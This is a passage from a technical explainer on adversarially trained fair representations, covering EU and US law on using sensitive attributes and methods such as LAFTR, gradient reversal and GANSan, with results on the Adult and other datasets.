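Even with 18 people, a measured success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 23 points either way. With two people, the adversary has almost nothing to learn from. A designer can seek out members of rare groups, merge categories, or hide each attribute separately and state that the combinations are not protected. Merging takes little effort, but it can conceal the group that fares worst.

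### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Sex and age are not special categories, so the GDPR's ordinary rules cover them.

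The EU's AI Act provides a public-interest exception for correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes many hiring and credit-scoring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since July 27, 2026. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of all other AI systems. The processing must be "strictly necessary". According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but the legislators restored the stricter test.

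Under these conditions, the organisation must document why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must pseudonymise the labels it uses to train the adversary, restrict access to them and keep them from other parties, which seems to rule out sending them to an outside vendor. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so a team that wants to retest its encoder after the population changes may need to collect labels again.

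Inferring labels from faces or voices also raises a legal problem, because Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that categorise people by using biometric data to infer race, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban does not cover labelling a lawfully acquired biometric dataset, so a team may still be able to label photographs for training, subject to other rules.

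### What United States law allows

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids American lenders to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), allows these questions when a lender is testing its own compliance and answering is voluntary, or when regulators require the data, notably on home loans. A mortgage lender may therefore hold labels that a credit-card company lacks.

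A lender that has the labels may still not be allowed to train on them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) bars creditors from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. An encoder doesn't receive S when it processes an application, but its designers used S in training it, and it is unclear whether that counts as considering S.

For decades, the main legal reason to correct such disparities was disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court decision on employment, which Congress later wrote into law. But correcting a disparity requires attention to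 the protected trait, and treating people differently because of that trait can also be unlawful.

In 2026 the federal government strongly favoured one side of this tension. The CFPB issued a rule in April, summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002*, stating that the credit act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Two lawsuits challenge it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

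In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. By October, the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute is still in force, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not end private or state-law claims.

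An employer can therefore face a private lawsuit for leaving a disparity in place and a federal objection for correcting it. *US federal* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the EEOC has also withdrawn its guidance on when employers may take voluntary affirmative action and rely on a good-faith defence. In April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

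Unlike a company with separate cut-offs for men and women, a company that uses an adversarially trained encoder can argue that it treats two applicants with identical records identically, whatever their sex. An opponent can reply that the company chose this treatment to change the groups' results. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, which may clarify part of the dispute. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

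## Training an encoder that hides the attribute

An organisation can train an encoder once it has labels for S and has decided what must be independent of S. Most later designs modify the one in Edwards and Storkey, so it is the best one to start with.

### Four networks and one loss

The encoder turns a record X into the representation R, and three other networks read R. The decoder tries to rebuild X from it, the predictor tries to predict the outcome Y, and the adversary tries to predict S. Training combines a score for each of the three:

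$$L = \alpha C + \beta D + \gamma E$$

C is the mean squared difference between the original record and the rebuilt one. E is the predictor's log loss, which is −log p when the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of p. For example, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. D is the adversary's log loss with the sign reversed, so it is high when the adversary predicts well.

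The encoder, decoder and predictor share one set of parameters, θ, which training adjusts to lower L. The adversary's parameters, φ, move to raise L:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; L(\theta,\phi)$$

Since C and E do not depend on φ, the adversary can raise L only by predicting S better.

The size of β relative to α and γ plays the same role as the fairness weight λ. A designer can set γ to zero if they have no particular task in mind, or α to zero if nobody will reuse the representation for other tasks. Either α or γ must be positive, because otherwise the encoder could give every record the same representation. Records with no known outcome are still useful, because only E depends on Y.

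Ideally the adversary would reach its optimum before every change to the encoder, but that would take far too long, so Edwards and Storkey alternate single steps. Their printed algorithm mixes up θ and φ in the two update lines, so that a literal reading overwrites each set of parameters with the other. It also uses α both for the weight on C and for the size of a training step. Here is a corrected version, with η for the step size:

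```
initialise θ (encoder, decoder, predictor) and φ (adversary)
turn ← adversary
repeat
    draw a random batch of records (X, Y, S)
    R ← Enc(X);  X' ← Dec(R);  Y' ← Pred(R);  S' ← Adv(R)
    C ← mean of ||X − X'||²
    D ← mean of [S log S' + (1 − S) log(1 − S')]
    E ← −mean of [Y log Y' + (1 − Y) log(1 − Y')]
    L ← αC + βD + γE
    if turn = adversary:   φ ← φ + η ∇φ L
    otherwise:             θ ← θ − η ∇θ L
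    pass the turn to the other side
until the stopping rule is met
```

On the encoder's turn, the program calculates how a small change to each number in R would affect D. It then adjusts the encoder to make the adversary's current guesses worse, while also taking C and E into account. The process may not converge. Edwards and Storkey say only that a solution, once reached, is a fixed point of the updates.

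### Results on Adult and Diabetes

Edwards and Storkey compared their method with Zemel and colleagues' clusters on two datasets. On Adult, the task was to predict income while hiding sex. They used 35,000 records for training and about 5,000 each for validation and testing. On Diabetes, which contains about 100,000 records from US hospitals, the task was to predict readmission while hiding whether the patient was white.

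They ran each method with 100 random settings on each of five random splits of the data. To choose among the runs, they used the score

$$\text{accuracy} - t \times \text{parity gap}$$

on the validation data, with t ranging from 0 to 3. At t = 1, narrowing the gap by one point is worth one point of accuracy. On the Adult test data, the adversarial method scored higher at every t, and the difference was statistically significant at most of them. On Diabetes it was significant up to a t of about 2. Edwards and Storkey published these results as graphs, without a table of accuracies and gaps.

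On Adult, the parity gap fell roughly linearly as the weight on concealment increased as a share of the combined weight on concealment and prediction, β/(β + γ). Beyond a certain point, further increases had little effect.

The winning runs were the best of 100, so a team that trains one encoder with one choice of settings will probably get worse results. The gaps were also measured on the predictor trained alongside the encoder, so anyone who later trains a different classifier on R has to rely on a mathematical argument instead.

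### Why defeating the adversary should protect later users

Suppose a classifier trained on R approves 30% of men and 10% of women. Anyone can turn it into a sex detector by guessing "man" for each person it approves and "woman" for everyone else. The detector is wrong about 70% of the men and 10% of the women, so its balanced error rate (BER) is 0.40.

The same trick works for any yes/no classifier g. Let S = 1 be the group that g approves more often. Then

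$$\text{BER}(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(g=0 \mid S=1) + P(g=1 \mid S=0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - \text{gap}(g)\big]$$

so the classifier's parity gap is 1 − 2 × BER(g). No detector can have a lower balanced error rate than the best possible one, whose rate is BER*. Therefore

$$\text{gap}(g) \le 1 - 2 \times \text{BER}^*$$

No classifier that uses only R can have a parity gap above 0.20 if BER* is 0.40, or any gap if BER* is 0.50.

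The bound requires the lowest achievable error rate, which the adversary from training may not reach. Suppose that adversary has a balanced error rate of 0.48. The formula then gives a limit of 0.04, but if a stronger network could reach 0.40, a later classifier could have a gap of 0.20. The adversary's own guesses are a classifier with a gap of 0.04, so a rate of 0.48 shows that a gap of at least 0.04 is possible but doesn't set a maximum.

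Edwards and Storkey's version of the result refers to the best adversary within some family of functions and covers only classifiers in that family. For the related guarantee in domain adaptation, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* specifies that the adversary's family should include the predictor's. Even a perfectly trained linear adversary therefore provides a guarantee only for linear classifiers, and a user may well train something more complicated.

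### Training both sides in one step

The gradient reversal layer from domain adaptation makes alternating turns unnecessary. A program passes one batch through all the networks and updates them together:

$$\theta_{enc} \leftarrow \theta_{enc} - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \theta_{enc}} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_S}{\partial \theta_{enc}}\right), \qquad \theta_{adv} \leftarrow \theta_{adv} - \eta \frac{\partial L_S}{\partial \theta_{adv}}$$

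L_Y and L_S are the log losses for predicting the outcome and the sensitive attribute. The minus sign before λ comes from the reversal layer, and standard software can handle the rest.

The position of λ determines whether it affects the adversary as well as the encoder. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, the layer multiplies the signal by −λ, as in the equations above, so λ affects only the encoder. In the longer 2015 paper, λ multiplies the adversary's whole loss. With plain gradient descent, a λ of 0.1 then also cuts the adversary's steps to a tenth of their size. Giving the adversary its own learning rate can offset this. In the photograph experiments in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the adversary's rate was five times the encoder's.

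Gradient reversal is still in use. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to a language model that classifies text. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On one of the paper's datasets, which has 15.9 million answers by 118,971 students to mathematics questions, the predictions were less accurate for students from poorer families.

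Dang and colleagues found that the adversary could only guess when λ was 1, but the gap in prediction quality between groups hardly changed in any setting that preserved accuracy. These findings can both be true because hiding group membership makes the groups' predictions alike, but one group's answers may still be harder to predict. Zhao and Gordon's results on Adult showed the same pattern.

The study also shows how to check the adversary. An adversary that has learned nothing has a log loss of log 2, or 0.693, only if the groups are equally large. Otherwise the figure is

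$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where p is one group's share. That is 0.536 for family income in Dang and colleagues' mathematics data and about 0.635 for sex in Adult. Anyone who expects 0.693 on Adult would mistake pure guessing for learning.

They also trained with a λ of only 0.1, to see whether the adversary could learn when the encoder put little weight on hiding the attribute. On a second dataset, the adversary's loss for sex fell to 0.666 with one kind of predictor, against 0.692 for guessing, so it could learn something. With another kind it learned nothing even at this λ, so its failure at λ = 1 is weak evidence that the encoder had removed the information.

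### A different adversary for each definition of fairness

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, by David Madras and colleagues, introduced a method known as LAFTR, which changes the adversary's loss. Log loss averages over people, so the larger group dominates. In their example, a representation consists of a single yes/no value:

| Out of 1,000 people | Value is 0 | Value is 1 |
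|---|---|---|
| Majority (950) | 920 | 30 |
| Minority (50) | 30 | 20 |

An adversary that minimises log loss estimates a 3% chance of minority membership when the value is 0 and a 40% chance when it is 1. Both are below 50%, so it classifies everyone as majority and appears to have detected no information about group membership. But a lender who approved people with a value of 1 would approve 40% of the minority and 3% of the majority.

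The example slightly overstates the problem, because the encoder learns from the adversary's probabilities, and 40% is very different from 3%. But the signal is weak. Knowing the value lowers the log loss by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.11 if both groups counted equally.

LAFTR uses the adversary's average absolute error within each group. For demographic parity, the adversary's score works out as

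$$\mathbb{E}[Adv(R) \mid S=1] - \mathbb{E}[Adv(R) \mid S=0]$$

which is the parity gap of its own guesses. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its score is the sum of this difference among high earners and the same difference among low earners. For equality of opportunity, the score includes people with only one of the two outcomes. Madras and colleagues chose the unfavourable outcome, although Hardt and colleagues had used the favourable one. They prove that the best adversary's score limits the corresponding gap for every classifier trained on R.

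In their tests on Adult, the adversary designed for a definition usually gave the best accuracy when that definition's gap was small. Elsewhere the advantage was uneven, which they attribute to unstable training. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports the gaps for each version of LAFTR on Adult:

| Adversary designed for | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap among low earners |
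|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| Equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Equality of opportunity (low earners) | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

The equalized-odds gap adds the difference between men's and women's error rates among high earners to the same difference among low earners. In the model trained for demographic parity, the difference among high earners is about 22 percentage points. Choosing an adversary means choosing a definition of fairness, so a designer has to decide on the definition before training.

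Madras and colleagues then tested whether an encoder could serve tasks it had not been trained for. Using insurance claims and medical records from more than 60,000 patients, they trained an encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70. It had to reconstruct the data while defeating an equalized-odds adversary, with an index of the risk of death as Y. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict ten medical conditions.

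LAFTR had the smallest equalized-odds gap of five methods in seven of the ten conditions, with a slight loss of accuracy. The paper reports an average improvement of about 20% over a classifier trained on the raw data, but the mean gaps in its table are 0.158 with LAFTR and 0.261 without it, a reduction of 39%.

However, the results varied a lot by condition, and the gap was still 0.439 for one group of metabolic disorders. Lechner and colleagues' theorem about reusing one representation for several tasks gives no reason to expect better results.

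### Hiding the attribute from the prediction alone

A team that builds its own classifier may not need to remove the attribute from a representation for others to use. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the adversary receives only the classifier's prediction, as a score, plus the true outcome when the goal is equalized odds.

Their main innovation concerns how the classifier updates its weights. Let g be the gradient of its prediction loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's weights. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Ordinary training therefore moves along −g, while hiding S means moving along +h. Zhang and colleagues' classifier moves along

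$$-\left(g - \text{proj}_h\, g - \alpha h\right)$$

where proj_h g is the part of g that lies along h, and α is the fairness weight.

Suppose g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Combining the two aims gives a step of −g + h = (−2, −4). Its first number is negative, so the step lowers the adversary's loss and makes sex easier to predict. Removing (3, 0), the part of g along h, changes the step to (1, −4), which raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the prediction loss.

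On Adult, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and aimed for equalized odds:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners wrongly predicted to be high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and neither of the remaining differences between the sexes is statistically significant. But the miss rates became equal almost entirely because the classifier missed more high-earning men. It recognised 2,062 of 3,256 before the change and 1,840 after. The number of high-earning women it recognised barely changed, from 325 of 590 to 327. The counts also imply that the parity gap fell from 17 points to 10. Equalized odds permits the remaining gap.

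This approach protects only the classifier trained with the adversary. Madras and colleagues trained a network with this kind of adversary in their medical experiment. Other classifiers that reused its internal representation had a mean equalized-odds gap of 0.249, barely below the 0.261 for raw data.

Another drawback of both designs is that an organisation copying them needs every applicant's S when it makes a decision. Zhang and colleagues usually give the classifier S as an input. In one artificial example, the classifier learned to subtract S from a proxy so that the remainder no longer depended on S. Madras and colleagues also gave S to their encoder. A lender that is not allowed to ask for S would have to train without that input.

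### Measuring distance instead of guessing

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, replace the adversary's guesses with a measure called the Wasserstein distance. If the two groups' representations were two piles of sand, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting the amount of sand times the distance it travels. A network called a critic, D, estimates it:

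$$W = \frac{1}{K} \max_{D} \big(\mathbb{E}[D(R) \mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[D(R) \mid S=1]\big)$$

The critic may output any number, but its slope may not exceed K. One way to enforce this limit is to clip the critic's weights to a fixed range after every update. When the groups are far apart, a well-trained critic still gives the encoder a useful gradient, whereas the gradient of log loss vanishes.

Feng and colleagues show that if a classifier's score also has a slope of at most K, the groups' average scores can differ by no more than K times the distance W. With a slope of 10 and a distance of 0.002, the limit is 0.02. They also argue that no classifier could then predict S better than guessing, but that is true only if the distance is exactly zero. Suppose every man's representation is 0 and every woman's is 0.001. The distance is only 0.001, but a cut-off at 0.0005 separates the sexes perfectly.

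Their critic was also linear, so it could compare only averages. If every man's representation were 0 and the women's were split evenly between −1 and +1, both averages would be 0 and the critic would detect no difference.

Still, the method did well on the measure Feng and colleagues used. On Adult, they hid race, recorded in five categories, which reduced the ratio of the highest to the lowest average predicted score among racial groups from 1.70 to 1.01. The F1 score, which combines the share of high earners a classifier finds with how often its high-earner predictions are right, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. An encoder of the same shape with no critic reached only 0.53, so about half the loss seems to come from compressing each record into ten numbers. The classifier in this test was linear, like the critic. When Feng and colleagues tried the adversaries of Edwards and Storkey and of Madras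 and colleagues, new classifiers could usually separate the groups even though the adversaries had failed to, so this needs to be tested separately after training.

### Choosing the settings

How large the adversary should be depends on its input. Zhang and colleagues argue that a very simple adversary is enough when the input is a single score and the outcome and S are both categorical. A whole representation can carry information about S in more ways than a single score can. Edwards and Storkey tried adversaries with one to three hidden layers. Madras and colleagues used one hidden layer of eight units on Adult, while the 2026 photograph experiments used layers of 256 and 128 units. Since the protection depends on the best possible adversary, the larger sizes are safer in principle.

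However, a strong adversary can make training harder. If it gives the correct sex a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the log loss passed back through its output is scaled by 0.01, compared with 0.5 when it is guessing, so the encoder has almost nothing to learn from. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%. On Adult, the lower threshold would be almost useless because two-thirds of the people are men, and an adversary that always guessed "male" would exceed 60%. The threshold should therefore use balanced accuracy.

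Madras and colleagues followed the usual default of updating the encoder and its adversary once each per batch. Before each encoder update, Feng and colleagues instead updated the critic until its estimate of the distance changed by less than 0.001. This takes more computation but keeps the estimate current.

The fairness weight, α, can start low and rise during training. Zhang and colleagues' classifier at first got stuck in poor solutions, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Raising α in proportion to √t, where t counts the training steps, helped considerably. They also shrank the classifier's step size in proportion to 1/t to keep the weights from diverging. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fairness in Deep Learning* that a large fairness weight can harm accuracy, so it makes sense to train with several final values of α and compare the results.

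Madras and colleagues' rule for choosing when to stop training is worth copying. They saved the encoder every 50 passes through the data, trained seven new classifiers on each saved version, and kept the version whose classifiers had the lowest median sum of error and gap on the validation data. This tests the encoder against the kind of user it is supposed to withstand, although those users are not trying to recover S.

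### Signs of failure

| What the team sees | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone gets the same prediction, or the rebuilt records hardly vary | A constant representation | More weight on prediction or reconstruction |
| The gap and the adversary's loss keep swinging | Oscillation, as each side undoes the other's last change | Smaller, shrinking steps; saved versions to return to |
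| The adversary only guesses, even with λ near zero | An adversary that is too weak, or a coding error | A larger adversary, or more updates for it |
| The adversary is nearly perfect and the encoder has stopped improving | An adversary that is too strong | Pauses for the adversary, or a Wasserstein critic |
| The adversary's balanced error rate is well above 0.5 | An encoder that has misled the adversary without removing S | More updates for the adversary before measuring again |

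The last sign is easy to mistake for success. An adversary with a balanced error rate of 0.60 does worse than guessing, but reversing its answers lowers the rate to 0.40. By the earlier formula, some classifier could then have a parity gap of 0.20.

The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, shows how much results can vary. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* implements Zhang and colleagues' method and applies it to Adult to achieve demographic parity. With simple settings, the classifier predicted high incomes for 2% of women and 52% of men, a gap of 49 points, compared with about 20 in the data.

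A tuned example raises α over time and stops once the gap is below 0.03, accuracy is above 80%, and the classifier isn't putting almost everyone in one class. In the printed results, it predicted high incomes for 26% of women and 13% of men, so the gap had reversed. Another version, in Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, uses the same networks, schedule and random seed. It predicted high incomes for 7% of women and 10% of men, with an accuracy of 80.6%.

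In that second version, the gap was 0.0035 at the last check during training but 0.0334 on the test data, just over the limit. Teams should therefore apply the stopping rule to records that neither network has trained on, and keep a further set for the final measurement. A mistake in the example code may have contributed to the problem, as it squeezes the predictor's output to between 0 and 1 although the guide advises against this. An accuracy of 80.6% is also unimpressive, since predicting "low income" for everyone in Adult gives 76%.

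### A recent use: choosing treatments fairly

*FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) applies an adversary to rules that recommend one of several treatments for each person, to make each treatment equally common in both groups. Its measure of disparity is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' rates for each treatment, so 0 means identical rates and 1 means that the groups never receive the same treatment.

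The adversary takes as input the last hidden layer of the network that chooses the treatment. Training alternates between the adversary and this network. Because adversarial training is unstable, Chen and colleagues add a second penalty, based on the covariance between S and the network's outputs, which directly narrows the difference between the groups' average outputs.

One test used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients who received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. S indicated whether the patient's country was among the 30 richest per head. The disparity was 0.224 with a standard method built on the same kind of classifier and 0.037 with FairITR. An estimated 38.4% of patients would be alive and independent after six months with FairITR, compared with 37.6% with the standard method, a difference of only two or three standard errors.

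In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and three possible campaigns, FairITR cut the disparity from 0.498 to 0.048, while the expected share of customers who would visit the website stayed at about 18%. Deleting S reduced the disparity only to 0.478. Deletion worked much better on the stroke data, where it left a disparity of 0.076.

Removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty made the disparity worse on both datasets, but the penalty was much easier to tune. In the marketing data, raising the penalty's weight steadily reduced the disparity, though high weights also reduced website visits somewhat. The adversary worked best at a weight of 0.05. Larger weights generally increased the disparity, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they make training more unstable.

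The proof of fairness assumes a perfect adversary, but the adversary used in training was linear. The results are direct measurements of the treatment recommendations, so they don't depend on the proof, but they don't show that the hidden layer is free of S. Equal treatment rates may also be the wrong goal for some medical decisions. If patients in poorer countries tend to arrive with strokes that call for a different drug, equalizing the rates would withhold that drug from some of them.

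## Editing records while keeping them readable

Edited records are readable, and an organisation can use them with software that accepts only the original columns. A job applicant might also want to remove sensitive attributes from their own record before sending it, so that the employer never receives the original. Both uses require a network whose output has the same format as its input.

### Training a sanitiser

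Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, built such a network and called the method GANSan. Their "sanitiser" takes a complete record, including S and the outcome Y, plus random noise, and outputs new values for every column except S. The adversary, called the discriminator, tries to predict S from the new record. Because of the noise, the same record can come out differently each time, which makes the edits harder to reverse.

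The sanitiser's loss has two parts:

$$\alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \text{BER}\right) + (1-\alpha)\, d(\text{original}, \text{edited})$$

BER is the adversary's balanced error rate, and d measures how far the edited values are from the originals. With α = 0 the sanitiser is trained only to copy the record, and with α = 1 it is trained only to hide S. The first part of the formula is zero when the adversary is guessing (BER = 0.5). It becomes negative if the BER rises higher, so the sanitiser can also lower it by misleading the adversary without removing S. The adversary trains on 50 batches for every batch the sanitiser gets, so it should not stay misled for long.

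In early experiments, d combined the changes in all columns into one number, and the sanitiser learned to output the same record for everyone. Aïvodji and colleagues fixed this by calculating a separate loss for each column and adjusting the network with each loss in turn.

### Which data to edit

On Adult, with α = 0.9875, three kinds of new attacker predicted sex with balanced error rates of 0.14 to 0.18 from the original records and 0.47 to 0.48 from the edited records.

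The effect on income predictions depends on which data pass through the sanitiser. The table gives results for gradient boosting, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. The third column lists the labels used to measure accuracy.

| What the sanitiser edits | Training columns / labels | New columns / labels | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original / original | Original / original | 86.3% | 17.1 points |
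| Everything | Edited / edited | Edited / edited | 96.5% | 4.5 points |
| All columns, but no labels | Edited / original | Edited / original | 91.2% | 5.3 points |
| Only the training data | Edited / edited | Original / original | 72.4% | 11.1 points |
| Only new people's columns | Original / original | Edited / original | 83.1% | 3.5 points |

The 96.5% is the accuracy at predicting the edited labels. The sanitiser changed about 7.6% of all income labels and 11.4% of women's, so the 96.5% is not comparable with the 86.3%.

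The 91.2% is odder because it refers to people's original incomes. Editing the other columns cannot add information about income unless the editor has access to the income. GANSan's sanitiser receives income, Y, as an input and has probably encoded information about it in the other columns. Aïvodji and colleagues instead attribute the similar rise in the fully edited data to the records becoming more consistent with their labels and more alike. In their comparison, GANSan is much more accurate than earlier methods such as Edwards and Storkey's, but this is unfair to the earlier methods because they do not receive the outcome as an input.

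Editing only the training data worked worst. The resulting classifier was less accurate than always predicting "low income", which is correct for about 75% of these records.

The last row applies to the job applicant, who sends an edited record to a classifier that somebody else has already trained. The parity gap fell by more than 13 points, and accuracy by only three. Other classifiers lost more accuracy, with a neural network falling from 83.8% to 77.2% and a support vector machine from 77.6% to 66.1%. The test also gave the sanitiser each person's true income. A real applicant has no outcome to enter yet, so anyone planning this use should train and test a sanitiser without Y.

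How well an applicant's sensitive attribute is hidden also depends on whether other people edit their records. *Fair mapping* (Gambs, 2022) reports tests of GANSan on a mixture of edited and unedited records. The attribute stayed hidden as long as at least half of the records were edited, but not if only one group used GANSan. If only women edit their records, for example, signs of editing show that an applicant is a woman.

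The results on German Credit are worse. This dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants, and S is whether the applicant is young, with the cutoff at age 25. At α = 0.9968 the attackers' balanced error rates rose from 0.25–0.37 to 0.32–0.45. But when the sanitiser edited everything, the parity gap for gradient boosting grew from 10.3 to 21.1 points, and the gaps for the other two classifiers also grew. The paper's text nevertheless describes the risk of discrimination as reduced. The figures are noisy because each of the ten test sets had only about 19 young applicants. Still, a larger gap is quite possible at these error rates, since the earlier formula allows a gap of up to about 35 points at a rate of 0.32.

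### Is the edited person still plausible?

Aïvodji and colleagues show a few Adult records before and after editing. The record below changed about half as much as the most altered record in the same test.

| Column | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 29.8 |
| Education | High school | High school |
| Marital status | Never married | Never married |
| Occupation | Sales | Farming or fishing |
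| Weekly hours | 40 | 42.4 |
| Capital gain | About $4,800 | 0 |
| Income | Above $50,000 | $50,000 or less |

Apart from the fractional age, the edited record is believable, but it doesn't accurately describe the applicant who supplied the data. If a lender refused this applicant and gave farm work as the reason, the explanation would be easy to understand but false.

The most heavily altered record originally described a divorced, Black state employee from Jamaica with a doctorate. The sanitiser turned this person into a married, white federal clerk from Peru, changing race although its task was to hide sex. The edited record is also inconsistent, because it lists a bachelor's degree but an education level of 9.4, on a scale where 9 means high school.

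At the other extreme, the sanitiser raised a 49-year-old clerk's age by 0.4 years, cut his working week by about an hour, and left him listed as a "Husband". Keeping that label doesn't reveal sex if the sanitiser gives it to women as often as to men, but the label then loses its meaning, even though the column still looks normal.

At settings this strong, three-quarters of the categorical columns had between 10% and 40% of their entries changed. A team that wants readable output should therefore check more than the average distance between old and new records. It could also count impossible combinations of values and list the columns that must stay accurate because staff will verify them or quote them to applicants.

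### Putting a limit on the changes

Someone who chooses α in GANSan finds out only afterwards how much the records have changed. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, set the limit first. Let g be the network that edits records, h the adversary, ℓ the adversary's loss and d the distortion of a record. The game is

$$\min_g \max_h \; -\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(g(X)), S)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(g(X), X)] \le D$$

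The adversary tries to make its loss small, and g tries to make it large without letting the average distortion exceed D. Ordinary training cannot enforce such a limit directly, so Kairouz and colleagues add a penalty to g's loss:

$$\rho \, \max(0,\ \text{average distortion} - D)^2$$

The penalty is zero within the limit, and ρ grows during training so that exceeding the limit becomes ever more costly.

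The limit applies to the average, so the network may alter one record beyond recognition if it barely changes the others. Gambs also objects that ordinary users cannot easily tell what a given value of D means, and that suitable values differ between datasets.

What g removes depends on the adversary's loss. With log loss, the best adversary outputs the true probability of each value of S given the edited record R. Its average loss is then the conditional entropy H(S | R), which is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing R. The mutual information between R and S is

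$$I(R;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$$

Since editing cannot change H(S), raising the adversary's loss is the same as lowering the mutual information, which is zero only when R and S are independent. Other losses lead to other targets:

| Adversary's loss | Best adversary's answer | What the editing network minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | The probability of each value of S | Mutual information |
| 0–1 loss, which counts wrong guesses | The most probable value of S | The chance of a correct guess |
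| Squared error, for a numerical S | The average of S given R | The precision of the best estimate of S |

Kairouz and colleagues also use an adjustable family of losses that runs from log loss to 0–1 loss and beyond. They state that every loss in the family leads to demographic parity if the distortion limit is loose enough, but this is wrong for 0–1 loss. Log loss is the safer choice because, under 0–1 loss, the best guess can be "majority" for everyone even when the records would let a lender treat the groups very differently, as in the earlier example with a small minority.

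To check that training finds good solutions, they used artificial data for which the best edit is known. Each of 32 columns follows a normal curve with variance σᵢ², centred on μᵢ in one group and −μᵢ in the other. If the edit consists of adding random noise, the noise in column i should have the variance

$$\max(0,\ c\,|\mu_i| - \sigma_i^2)$$

where c is as large as the distortion limit permits. Columns that separate the groups clearly get the most noise, and columns whose own variation already masks the difference get none. Against the strongest possible attacker, the trained network did almost as well as the exact solution: the attacker's accuracy differed by at most about 0.7 points.

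On Adult, editing reduced a classifier's accuracy on sex from 85% to 66%, the share of men in the test data. Income accuracy fell from 84.5% to about 82%, but the parity gap came close to zero only when income accuracy was down to about 79%. This is probably because the records at 82% still held some information about sex, but not enough to change the best guess from "man" to "woman" for many people.

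### Moving one group towards the other

GANSan learns a compromise between the groups, which may not resemble any real population. Gambs proposes Fair Mapping, which leaves the better-off group's records unchanged and makes everyone else's more like them. On the Adult dataset, it makes women's records look like men's.

Training combines four aims. The network should return men's records unchanged. A classifier trained to predict sex from the original data should classify women's edited records as men's. A Wasserstein critic, like the one Feng and colleagues used, should measure little distance between these edited records and real men's records. An adversary should be unable to distinguish the two groups. The last aim is necessary because the network could otherwise edit every woman's record to describe the same kind of man, such as a salesman. Each record would look like a man's, but "salesman"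 would strongly suggest that the person was a woman.

With this method, a lender can keep its existing classifier, because the edited records resemble ones the classifier has already processed. Applicants also do not have to state their sex, although the network must in effect infer it to change only the women's records.

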